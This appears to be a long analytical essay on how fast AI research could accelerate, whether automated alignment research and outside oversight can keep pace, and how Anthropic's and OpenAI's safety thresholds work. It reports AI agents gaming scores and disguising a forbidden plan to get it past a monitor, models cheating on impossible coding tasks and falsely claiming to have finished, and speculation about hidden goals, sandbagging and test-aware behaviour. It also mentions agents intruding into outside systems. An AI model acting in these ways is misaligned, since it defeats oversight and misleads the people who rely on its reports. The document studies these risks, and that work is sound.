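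In its four fast years, DNA sequencing made as much progress as about 16 years at the old pace would have brought. Four years would be a very long burst for AI safety work. At 5x, AI progress that would take 24 months at the baseline pace takes less than five, so an acceleration can use up the whole window for safety action long before anyone could tell whether it will last.

Jumps and changes of pace also tend to happen together. In 14 of Grace's 15 trends, at least one sharp change of pace coincided with a jump. Twenty trends had a jump of more than ten years, so about 70% of those also changed pace at a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. It still matters for Toby Ord's suggestion that part of Anthropic's recent progress was a one-off jump from a bigger training run, because a jump is no reason to expect progress to return to its old pace.

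A good fit to past data also doesn't show when an acceleration will stop. The size of the Royal Navy's largest ships followed a hyperbola that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. About a decade earlier, the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. Its cargo holds were never full, and Grace's impression is that on many measures nobody built a larger ship for 40 years.

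These cases show that technologies sometimes speed up more than five-fold, so a five-fold acceleration of AI progress isn't absurd. But we can't use them to estimate how likely that is, because the researchers picked cases that looked unusual. Most of the accelerations came from a switch to a new method, such as jet engines or parallel sequencing. Better sequencing machines did not design their successors, so their history gives little evidence about what happens when AI improves AI.

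### Growth modes in the world economy

Some economists look for that kind of loop in the history of the whole economy. In 2000, Robin Hanson described human history as a sequence of growth modes, each with a fairly steady doubling time. World output doubled roughly every 220,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years after the spread of farming and every 15 years in the industrial era. Growth became about 250 times as fast with the spread of farming and another 60 times as fast with industry. A similar speedup today would make the economy double every three weeks to three months.

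David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, instead fitted a single continuously accelerating curve, with random shocks, to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. The median projection in his 2020 paper goes to infinity in 2047. He took this as a sign that the world economy is less stable than steady growth of 3% a year makes it look, not as a prediction that output would become infinite.

In such models, more people have more ideas, which improve technology, and better technology feeds more people. This feedback loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children, and world growth has slowed since the 1960s. AI could restore the loop, because a richer economy could build more AI researchers much faster than it can raise human ones. But people disagree about whether those researchers would speed up growth enough, and they can't settle that from the historical curve.

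Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, raised another objection in 2020. Output figures for the distant past are largely guesses, and he argued that they don't show whether growth accelerated smoothly or in a few separate bursts with different causes. Hanson's pattern has only two transitions, so nobody can tell whether a third would be similar. Both models describe changes over decades or millennia, so even if they are right, they can't show whether AI progress would go from 5x to 10x in two months or in two years.

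### The change in AI trends in 2024

AI progress has sped up at least once. Epoch AI estimates that the best models improved by about 8 points a year on its index before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, an increase of roughly 90%. The estimates for the years before 2023 are very uncertain.

METR's time horizon also began to grow faster, by 40% from October 2024 according to Epoch AI. When METR introduced the measure in 2025, it estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead had shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, after METR revised its set of tasks and new models stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). A drop in doubling time from seven months to four is an acceleration of about 1.75x.

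New training methods explain the 2024 change better than AI labour does. The change roughly coincided with the first reasoning models and with a growing use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Epoch AI got the best fit from separate lines for reasoning models and other models, with reasoning models starting higher and then improving two to three times as fast. METR's trial found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower in early 2025, so AI is very unlikely to have doubled the pace of AI research a year earlier.

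What happens after AI progress accelerates depends on the cause. If the cause is a new training method, progress can slow again once researchers have used up the method's easy gains, as it did in DNA sequencing. Progress from AI labour can keep accelerating, because each improvement in AI can speed up the research that produces the next one.

Some of the measured change could also come from the index's scale. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI, compares Epoch's index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. It also points out that people design benchmarks with current models in mind. If many of the new tests in 2024 happened to suit reasoning models, the index would have risen faster than general ability did.

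The 2024 change also makes "5x" ambiguous. METR's reference period for Anthropic begins in March 2024, so nearly all of it falls after the change. Compared with the pace before 2024, Anthropic's 1.9x would be very roughly 3.6x, and 5x on METR's baseline would be more than 9x. This conversion is crude because Epoch's figure covers the whole industry. But a company that promises to act at "5x" could nearly double the pace it allows before acting by choosing the later baseline.

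### Compute or AI labour in 2026

Claude Mythos Preview seemed to bring another acceleration in spring 2026. On Anthropic's own index, it represented about six months of progress in two months, but outsiders who converted its score to Epoch's scale found it roughly on trend. Todd considered four explanations: chance or catching up with competitors, an unusually large increase in training compute, general skills that help AI with long tasks, and more productive researchers. He thought the first two were the most plausible. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it was about five times as large.

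Todd doubted that AI labour was the main cause because its uplift looked too small. In Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt estimated that AI made engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. He assumed that better algorithms supply perhaps 60–80% of progress. At 70%, the square-root rule gives about 1.18 times, which is within his range.

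In its November assessment, METR attributes much more of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI, mainly on evidence from unreleased models. The public record doesn't yet show a second change of pace. In September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024.

### How forecasts of acceleration have done

The *AI 2027* scenario contains unusually precise predictions, and its authors have graded them. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) estimates that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, reached 74.5% by mid-2025, compared with a predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion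 in October 2025, at least four months later than predicted.

The overall grade of 65% is an average over categories. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which the forecasters consider less informative than what AI can do.

In August, Lifland and colleagues raised the grade to 70–90%. Progress had not necessarily sped up by that much, because they had also dropped some old predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, where progress had been slower than predicted.

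The scenario's most relevant prediction for takeoff, that AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, was among the hardest to grade. In February, progress on this measure scored only 17%. One of the scenario's authors explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that nobody can observe the number directly, and that the score was so low mainly because the team had revised its estimate of the starting point. AI Futures Project now thinks AI helped researchers about as much in late 2025 as it had originally assumed for early 2025. By November, after METR's assessment, the team put the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of the scenario. Much of the change between the two grades came from better evidence, so neither reliably shows how fast the acceleration is growing.

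Cotra made a similar mix of errors in her own predictions for 2025. She somewhat overestimated benchmark scores and greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. Forecasters who rely on benchmarks may therefore overestimate or underestimate how useful AI has become.

Greenblatt at first expected AI progress in 2026 to be slightly slower than in 2025, because reinforcement learning had already supplied some easy gains and companies had started to spend more on each task. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he instead expects progress to be "a decent amount faster", because of larger training runs and more help from AI. He had also thought that AI could handle software tasks about four times as long as METR's if the results were easy to check, and now thinks the factor is about 20. He raised his probability that AI research will be fully automated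 by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

His revised forecast was right about the direction for Anthropic, but he expected AI to speed up progress by at most 1.3x this year, while the estimate based on METR's assessment is 1.7x. Epoch's public index hasn't shown the faster pace.

The AI Futures team's dates have moved just as quickly. Before November, the team's most regular forecasts were for the "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. These are the median dates:

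| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The August dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Three extrapolation methods gave similar results that month, which the team found somewhat encouraging, but the agreement was weaker support than it seemed because the same people had chosen the inputs to all three. Three months later, METR published an assessment that even the most aggressive version of the team's model had not predicted.

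Forecasts can also move later, as the team's did during 2025. Lifland's 80% interval in August ran from June 2027 to October 2070, so a date two or three years before his median would have surprised him only mildly.

For safety work, such revisions can matter as much as the pace of progress. Around the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast put the Automated Coder almost four years away. By August, about eight months later, it was only 15 months away. Someone who wanted a safeguard ready by the original date, and needed two years to build it, could have planned to start in late 2027, which is when Kokotajlo's August forecast had the coder arriving.

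## Whether safety research speeds up too

The AI systems that speed up capabilities research could also do safety research, so years' worth of safety work might be done in a few months. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI speeds up the development of even more capable AI. In the other, people use AI that is safe enough to work with to get better at handling the next, more capable systems. He is most scared of scenarios in which fast AI labour drives the first loop while the second still depends on a small number of slow human researchers.

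The outlook is encouraging if the second loop works well. When labour and experiment compute count equally, a company at 5x has a labour uplift of 81x. A gap that would last 24 months at the baseline pace then lasts 4.8 months, but if the company's safety researchers get the same uplift, each does about 32 years of work in that time. At 10x, the gap lasts 2.4 months, but the uplift is 361x, so each researcher does about 72 years of work.

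Safety researchers also need chips for their experiments. If safety research speeds up only as much as software progress, by 9x in the five-fold case and 19x in the ten-fold case, each window still has room for more than three and a half years of safety progress at the old pace. One reason to expect similar speed-ups, given in *Automated AI R&D and AI alignment*, is that much alignment research is ordinary machine-learning work, such as writing and debugging code and collecting training data.

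### When part of the work stays at human speed

These figures assume that AI can speed up the whole job. Suppose instead that a safeguard takes W months at the old pace, that a share h of the work must still go at human speed, and that AI does the rest k times as fast. The safeguard then takes

W × (h + (1 − h)/k)

calendar months, which is Amdahl's law applied to safety work. The table uses a safeguard that takes 12 months, with a quarter of the work at human speed. It assumes that AI speeds up the rest exactly as much as it speeds up overall AI progress:

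| Pace of both | Human-speed part | Accelerated part | Total | Capability progress meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 3 months | 9 months | 12 months | 12 baseline months |
| 2x | 3 months | 4.5 months | 7.5 months | 15 baseline months |
| 5x | 3 months | 1.8 months | 4.8 months | 24 baseline months |
| 10x | 3 months | 0.9 months | 3.9 months | 39 baseline months |

At 10x, the safeguard is ready almost a month sooner than at 5x, but capabilities advance 15 more baseline months before then. During the accelerated part of the safeguard work, capabilities always advance nine baseline months, because the work and capabilities speed up by the same factor. The human-speed part takes three calendar months at any pace, during which capabilities advance 15 baseline months at 5x and 30 at 10x.

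If the dangerous capability is 24 baseline months away, the safeguard is ready just in time at 5x and a month and a half late at 10x. Faster AI researchers couldn't prevent the delay at 10x, because even if they did their part of the work instantly, the other three months of work would be longer than the 2.4-month window. Doing both parts at the same time would still take at least three months.

Doing some of the human-speed work early would help much more. If people finish half of it before the warning, the rest of the safeguard takes 1.5 + 0.9 = 2.4 months at 10x, which is just in time.

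Nobody has measured h, and the 25% is only an example. For this safeguard and this gap, h can be at most 25% at 5x and about 11% at 10x.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

An experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026 gives some idea of how fast the automated part could go. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models:

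- agreeing with a user's false beliefs (sycophancy)
- obeying harmful requests that someone has disguised (jailbreaks)
- following instructions hidden in data (prompt injection)
- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source doesn't support (hallucination)
- social bias
- violating privacy
- exploiting a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants (reward hacking)
- concealing uncertainty

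For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. The score combined three to five benchmarks and was above zero only if the method improved all of them. The agents never saw the test questions, and a separate evaluator disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

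The agents' top method for each of the ten failures also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents didn't know about. The improvements held up on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each on a method of their own. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. But the humans couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

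Another result is more directly relevant to h. Agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, so people may not need to set the direction of research on problems with a clear score. Each agent also cost only about $4 an hour to run, so running five agents for 48 hours cost less than $1,000, not counting the chips for training.

In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. At 10x, capabilities advance in 60 hours by less than they would in a month at the baseline rate. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 did not have to identify the failures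 itself.

People had chosen the ten failures and checked the benchmarks before the agents started. The agents can't train a model to avoid a failure that nobody has thought to test for, or one so rare that it hardly ever appears in tests. Hidden failures are harder still to address, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could score well and remain dangerous. In the trials on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model more aware of being tested, but the model might already have been able to recognise the tests. They did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

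A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a lucky score. In a few cases, an agent disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the AI reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

### What stays at human speed

Judging whether a result is right may take up much of h. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) concerns tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Alignment research has many such tasks. For example, researchers can't safely put a powerful model where it could do serious harm to see what happens, so they test it in artificial settings or study weaker models. They then have to judge how much the results reveal about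 the powerful model in real use.

Combining the results is also difficult. Suppose a model has a hidden goal, and each of ten studies has a 30% chance of missing it. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false, and all miss the goal when it is false, that chance is at least 5%. AI agents could produce hundreds of such studies in a week, but someone would still have to find the shared assumptions, and AI agents trained on the same data may not notice them.

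Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people check it. Some only has to improve a number, as in Anthropic's experiment. Some resembles ordinary science, where people judge experiments and interpretations, but new data can prove those judgments wrong. He calls the rest conceptual research, where people mostly have to think about whether an argument is right and have a much weaker record of judging correctly. He proposes first automating the research that experiments can check, then using that automated research to develop better ways of checking conceptual research.

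If this worked, people would not need to check every result themselves. Suppose they can mark physics problems of difficulty one and two, but not three. They could train an AI on problems of difficulty one and test it on difficulty two, which would give some evidence of how well it would do at difficulty three. People could also let automated research continue while they review it, and step in only when they find a problem. Both approaches would reduce h.

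Capabilities researchers face some of the same problems, since an AI that cheats on coding tasks wastes their time too. Carlsmith takes some comfort from this, because companies have a strong commercial reason to solve such problems. However, a company can retry a failed training run but might not get a second chance after trusting a dangerous model. A reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* adds that companies can ultimately measure capabilities by results such as revenue. Alignment has no equivalent measure, so capabilities research may be easier to automate.

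Some tests take a long time to run, even if people can judge the results quickly. Anthropic's agents could try hundreds of methods because each took about half an hour to train. But Chen and colleagues expect that some more serious failures will appear only when an AI has worked on a task for days. If each trial took five days and researchers needed its result to design the next, ten trials would take 50 days. With a 10x acceleration, capabilities would advance in those 50 days as much as they would in about 16 months at the baseline pace. Chen and colleagues suggest training AI to predict which methods will work, so that researchers run long tests only on the most promising ones.

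Changing a company's security also takes time. AI might write new access rules in minutes, but staff still have to install equipment, move running systems over and keep essential work going. Outside audits and new laws could add months or years.

### Whether an AI can vouch for its successor

People could reduce h much further if they could let AI decide whether the next model is safe. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, people and today's AI agents assess the next generation of agents. If that generation looks safe, it helps assess the one after it, and people gradually hand over more of the work.

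This plan depends on the first agents being trustworthy. If they secretly pursue goals of their own, they can sabotage the research on their successors. Bowkis and colleagues of the UK's AI Security Institute argue that the assessments could be badly wrong even if no agent tries to deceive anyone. Training an AI on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. The agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them.

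Current models already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases. People can catch many such errors today by checking whether the code works. In most sciences, later experiments correct the mistakes that reviewers miss, but an overconfident safety assessment might lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

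Carlsmith agrees that automating alignment research could go wrong but thinks there is a real chance of doing it safely. He thinks it requires only AI that matches the best human experts, not a superintelligence. Building such a researcher safely should be no harder than aligning a superintelligence, and probably much easier. It may not develop secret goals, or people may be able to detect and prevent them. As a last resort, people could use an AI they don't trust and check its work very carefully, but he finds this frightening and would look for another plan first. A model with secret goals could also deliberately do worse research than it is capable of, and careful checking might not reveal this.

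An untrusted model can help show that its successor is dangerous, because people can check any dangerous flaw it demonstrates. It is much less useful for showing that the successor is safe, because if it reports no flaws, it may have missed or hidden some. People therefore need other evidence to approve a model, and collecting and judging that evidence is part of h.

### Time during takeoff and time before it

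Some people argue that a month during takeoff is worth more for safety than a month before it. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs this argument as a defence of OpenAI's strategy, without fully endorsing it. One reason, which Davidson also gives, is that researchers can then study very powerful systems directly. Others are that governments often act only once a problem is visible and that people adapt to a technology by using it. Reaching takeoff sooner could therefore make sense if it makes takeoff last longer.

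*Slowing AI* adds that companies will know better which models matter most and can put extra effort into making those models safe. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?* argues that a slower takeoff also makes institutions more likely to have trustworthy AI to help them.

The model in which a quarter of safety work stays at human speed supports part of this argument. One calendar month yields 2.5 months' worth of safety work at 5x and about 3.1 at 10x. But capabilities advance much faster, so for each baseline month of capability progress, safety research makes only half a month of progress at 5x and less than a third of a month at 10x. An extra month during takeoff is very valuable, but reaching takeoff sooner makes safety fall behind sooner unless it also makes takeoff last longer.

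One reader of the post about OpenAI's strategy guesses that pausing for six months now would leave about three months less later. In this model, three months at 5x are worth 7.5 months of safety work, more than the six months gained by pausing. Another reader thinks time during takeoff is ten times as valuable for alignment research. When h is 25%, safety work goes at most four times as fast, so speed alone can't explain a factor of ten. Most of the extra value would have to come from what researchers can learn by studying more powerful systems.

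A third reader objects that companies can't simply choose a slow takeoff, since takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology. *Slowing AI* also casts doubt on the idea that gaining time now usually means having less later. A company's lead over its competitors is an important exception, because a company that uses up its lead by slowing down now can't use it again during takeoff.

Even if time during takeoff is worth more, safety research done today can be especially valuable if takeoff is fast. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that people will do much less safety work in total before a fast takeoff, so each extra piece matters more, and they recommend that safety researchers focus on that scenario now. People could prepare long tests and improve security before the warning, and the model shows how much this can help. MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn against leaving every problem to future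 AI, because some problems will arise before AI can help and some opportunities to solve them will disappear early.

Carlsmith writes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that even if AI does nearly all the alignment research, how much time it has still matters. He works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.

### How much effort would have to go to safety

Safety research keeps pace if it speeds up by the same factor as capabilities. When part of it stays at human speed, the rest has to speed up even more, so safety needs a larger share of the company's AI labour and computing power. If AI speeds up the automated part of safety research as much as it speeds up overall progress, and doubling the effort makes that part go twice as fast, the share must grow by a factor of

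(1 − h) / (1 − h × s)

where s is the progress multiplier:

| Safety work at human speed | 2x | 5x | 10x |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.8 | Impossible |
| 25% | 1.5 | Impossible | Impossible |

Suppose a company devotes 10% of its research effort to safety before AI speeds anything up. If AI then makes research five times faster, but 10% of safety work stays at human speed, safety's share would have to rise to 18% to keep pace with the company's other research. If safety progress grows only with the square root of effort, the share would have to rise to about 32%.

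When h is 25%, no share is large enough for safety work to keep pace at 5x. The one-year safeguard in the earlier example was still ready in time because the gap of 24 baseline months was twice as long as the work required at the baseline pace. If new models required another year of safety work for every 12 baseline months of progress, unfinished work would accumulate.

The public has little reliable information about how much effort companies put into safety now. Companies don't routinely publish how they divide staff and computing power between safety and capabilities, and some research serves both. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on aligning superintelligence, but it disbanded the team responsible less than a year later. Even if the company had kept that promise, the figure would not show safety's share of its total research effort,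 because its computing power kept growing.

Carlsmith worries that companies will put too little computing power, staff time and leadership attention into automated alignment research even once it works. Companies can shift more of their chips to safety fairly quickly, but people who can judge alignment research are scarce and take years to train. A company that waits until takeoff to look for them will probably have to rely on the reviewers it already has.

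## How long oversight takes, and what is meant to trigger it

Outside oversight of AI companies also depends on a few experts, who have to get access to evidence, interpret it and persuade a company or a government to act on it. Recent audits, incidents and laws show how long these steps take. Multiplying a step's length in months by how many times faster AI is progressing gives the months of progress, at the baseline pace, that happen before the step ends.

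METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks. In that time, AI would make 55 weeks of baseline progress at 5x and 110 weeks at 10x. If a dangerous capability is 24 baseline months (about 104 weeks) away when the assessment begins, the assessment takes just over half of the time available at 5x. At 10x, the capability exists before the assessment ends. The 11 weeks don't include the preparation, which Anthropic began earlier in the year, according to the statement by McCandlish that ETV Bharat printed.

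Other steps take anything from days to years:

| Step | Calendar time | Baseline months at 2x | At 5x | At 10x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI traces the Hugging Face attack to its own agents | 9 days | 0.6 | 1.5 | 3 |
| METR publishes its investigation of the attack | 46 days | 3 | 8 | 15 |
| METR assesses Anthropic's acceleration | 11 weeks | 5 | 13 | 25 |
| Australia's government gets notice of an OpenAI agent's access to a Medicare portal | 84 days | 6 | 14 | 28 |
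| METR reviews Anthropic's August risk report, counted from the end of the period it covers | 113 days | 7 | 19 | 37 |
| Anthropic publishes its next risk report | Almost 6 months | 11 | 28 | 56 |
| Anthropic finds a gap in its bioweapon filters | 11 months | 22 | 55 | 110 |
| Each year between the signing of a law and the first audit under it | 12 months | 24 | 60 | 120 |
| The EU AI Act goes from proposal to enforcement | 63 months | 127 | 317 | 634 |

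Both Hugging Face times start on 11 July 2026, the first day of the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company concluded only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR published its independent investigation on 26 August.

The filter gap is the most worrying of the company delays because the safeguard already existed. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic had not noticed the gap, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

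The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the law's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Illinois's SB 315 also leaves a gap between its signing and the first audit of an AI company. With a five-fold acceleration, each year of such a gap would contain five years' worth of AI progress.

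All of these steps took place while progress ran at about 2x or less, so the columns for 5x and 10x assume that nobody would hurry. People would hurry in an emergency, but some steps are much easier to shorten than others.

### Which steps could be shorter

Incident detection could speed up the most, because software can do much of it. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an automated monitor at Anthropic checks every action of its research agents before they carry it out. The check usually takes seconds, a delay that would hardly matter even if AI progress were ten times faster. In August 2026 the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000.

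People check far less than automated systems do. Another system at Anthropic, which looks for problems that build up gradually, flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human. If the agents did five times as much work, the number of flags grew in proportion, and people still reviewed 50, they would see one flagged transcript in 10,000 instead of one in 2,000. Automated review could expand, but it needs chips. In one week in July, safety work accounted for about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development.

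Once a company knows that its agent has entered someone else's system, telling the owner takes very little work. A legal deadline could therefore cut most of a delay like the 84 days in the Australian case, not counting any days before the company knew.

Outside assessments could also be faster. Evaluators based permanently inside a company don't have to negotiate access or learn how its data are organised each time, and AI could do much of the statistical work. But METR's staff still disagreed about some of the evidence at the end of their assessment, and more computing power might not have settled those disagreements. Evaluators can't measure a change of pace, either, until the company has trained enough new models to reveal it.

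Risk reports come out at fixed intervals, which makes less sense as progress speeds up. Anthropic's policy calls for one every three to six months. If the company published one after every six months' worth of progress at the baseline rate, a report would be due about every 12 weeks at 2x and every five weeks at 5x. The August report is 186 pages long, and METR published its review almost 12 weeks later. At 5x, two more reports would appear before METR finished reviewing the first. Shorter updates on what had changed would be more useful than complete reports that reviewers don't have time to check.

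Annual reporting was already too slow to keep up with AI before the recent acceleration. The International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio and supported by 30 countries, first came out in January 2025. That October, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, explained why the report needed an early update. Over the first eight months of the year, the length of the software tasks that the best models could complete with 50% success grew from about 40 minutes of human work to more than two hours. METR counts those months as part of its baseline period. If progress were five times faster, an annual report would miss five times as much progress between editions.

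Legislation is the hardest to speed up. Legislatures can pass emergency laws in weeks, but a new regulator still has to hire people, write technical standards and give companies time to comply. Courts and elected representatives also have good reasons to take their time, since a badly designed law can be hard to repeal. The practical alternative is to pass the law beforehand and have its stricter rules take effect when a measured event occurs. The years of drafting would then happen before takeoff. AI companies' own safety policies are already written this way, so it matters a great deal which event they choose.

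### Anthropic's threshold

In version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026), AI reached the threshold for research acceleration if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either overall progress or researchers' productivity, so Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant the overall rate of progress in capabilities.

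The two readings set very different thresholds. Under the square-root rule, doubling researchers' productivity speeds up overall progress only about 1.2 times, and doubling overall progress takes a labour uplift of 9x. By their own estimates, Anthropic's staff had passed the lower threshold, a doubling of researcher productivity, by the spring.

The baseline and unit matter as much. An older version of the policy measured progress in effective compute, which it estimated had grown about 35-fold a year between early 2018 and early 2024. Its threshold, two years of progress at that rate within one year, is roughly a thousandfold increase. If effective compute has recently grown tenfold a year, as Davidson and Houlden assume, reaching the threshold would require three times the recent pace. By Epoch's index, however, the whole industry has progressed at nearly double its earlier pace since April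 2024, which is already close to two years of progress in one, and AI labour explains little of that speedup.

The threshold also requires AI to cause the acceleration. Doubling the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much is not enough if half of the increase comes from hiring. On METR's central figures, AI's part of the current pace is about 1.7x. If AI keeps supplying 80% of the acceleration, overall progress would have to reach about 2.25x for AI's part alone to reach 2x. If the pace doubles every four months, it will rise from the current 1.9x to 2.25x in a month, so it matters little in practice whether Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. If the pace has stopped rising, Anthropic might never cross it on this stricter reading.

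Within three months, Anthropic changed its assessment of whether it met the threshold. In August, it reported publicly that AI had not yet made research twice as fast. In the autumn, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, it warned investors in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 stated that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in a second amendment a day later, Anthropic said it had determined that it met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

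Zinner points out that the last two statements can both be true, because the system card covers only one model, while the filing relies on a forecast of Anthropic's future progress. A warning system based on forecasts has the advantage of giving the company time before the models arrive. But outsiders can't check a forecast about unreleased models, which also leaves a company free to forecast slower progress.

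METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July already met the threshold. If they did, Anthropic took 118 days to acknowledge it, during which AI advanced by nearly eight baseline months at 2x. At 5x, AI would advance by 19 baseline months in the same time, about four-fifths of the window in the example.

### What crossing it commits Anthropic to

The threshold no longer obliges Anthropic to stop. In February 2026 the company dropped its central promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, as Fortune (2026) noted when Anthropic later raised the idea of a wider pause. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic publishes risk reports with some redactions, aims to have independent outsiders review them, and keeps a public roadmap of planned safety work. Its leadership must approve large advances in capability.

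Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes all of this as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change the contents at any time. On external review, for instance, the company says only that it will "work towards a practice of" seeking it. He thinks the policy will still influence what Anthropic does, but that people ultimately have to trust the company.

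According to Rodriguez, by the time Anthropic reaches this threshold, it intends to have security that could stop the world's best-resourced hackers and to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development. Such safeguards take many months to install. Anthropic has told investors only that it is evaluating the implications of having crossed the threshold. The analysis McCandlish promised is also meant to include new steps to strengthen safety and security.

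The prospectus also shows why the company might be reluctant to do more. In a passage quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, Anthropic warns that its precautions could make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) identifies "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, as the core of the business plan. The filing presents it as something Anthropic must achieve or lose to its rivals. This gives the company a strong incentive to treat its own acceleration as good news.

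### OpenAI's threshold

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches the Critical level if it works as a superhuman research scientist, or if it causes a generational improvement, such as the step from the reasoning model o1 to its successor o3, "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024" and does so "sustainably for several months".

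The framework gives four weeks as an example of the faster time, so a generation corresponds to about 20 weeks of progress in 2024. The test is therefore close to a 5x progress multiplier over 2024.

Crossing this threshold has much heavier consequences than crossing Anthropic's. OpenAI requires safeguards before release at the High level, and also during development at the Critical level. For self-improvement, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet the Critical standard. However, it may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack, so the threshold could change.

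OpenAI's first Critical rating was for cybersecurity. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence in August 2026 that its model Astra might qualify. The company first said on 7 August that it couldn't rule this out, and it confirmed the rating on 1 September, 25 days later. With a five-fold acceleration, about four months of progress at the baseline rate would fit into those 25 days. A test of self-improvement that has to last several months can't produce a result in that time.

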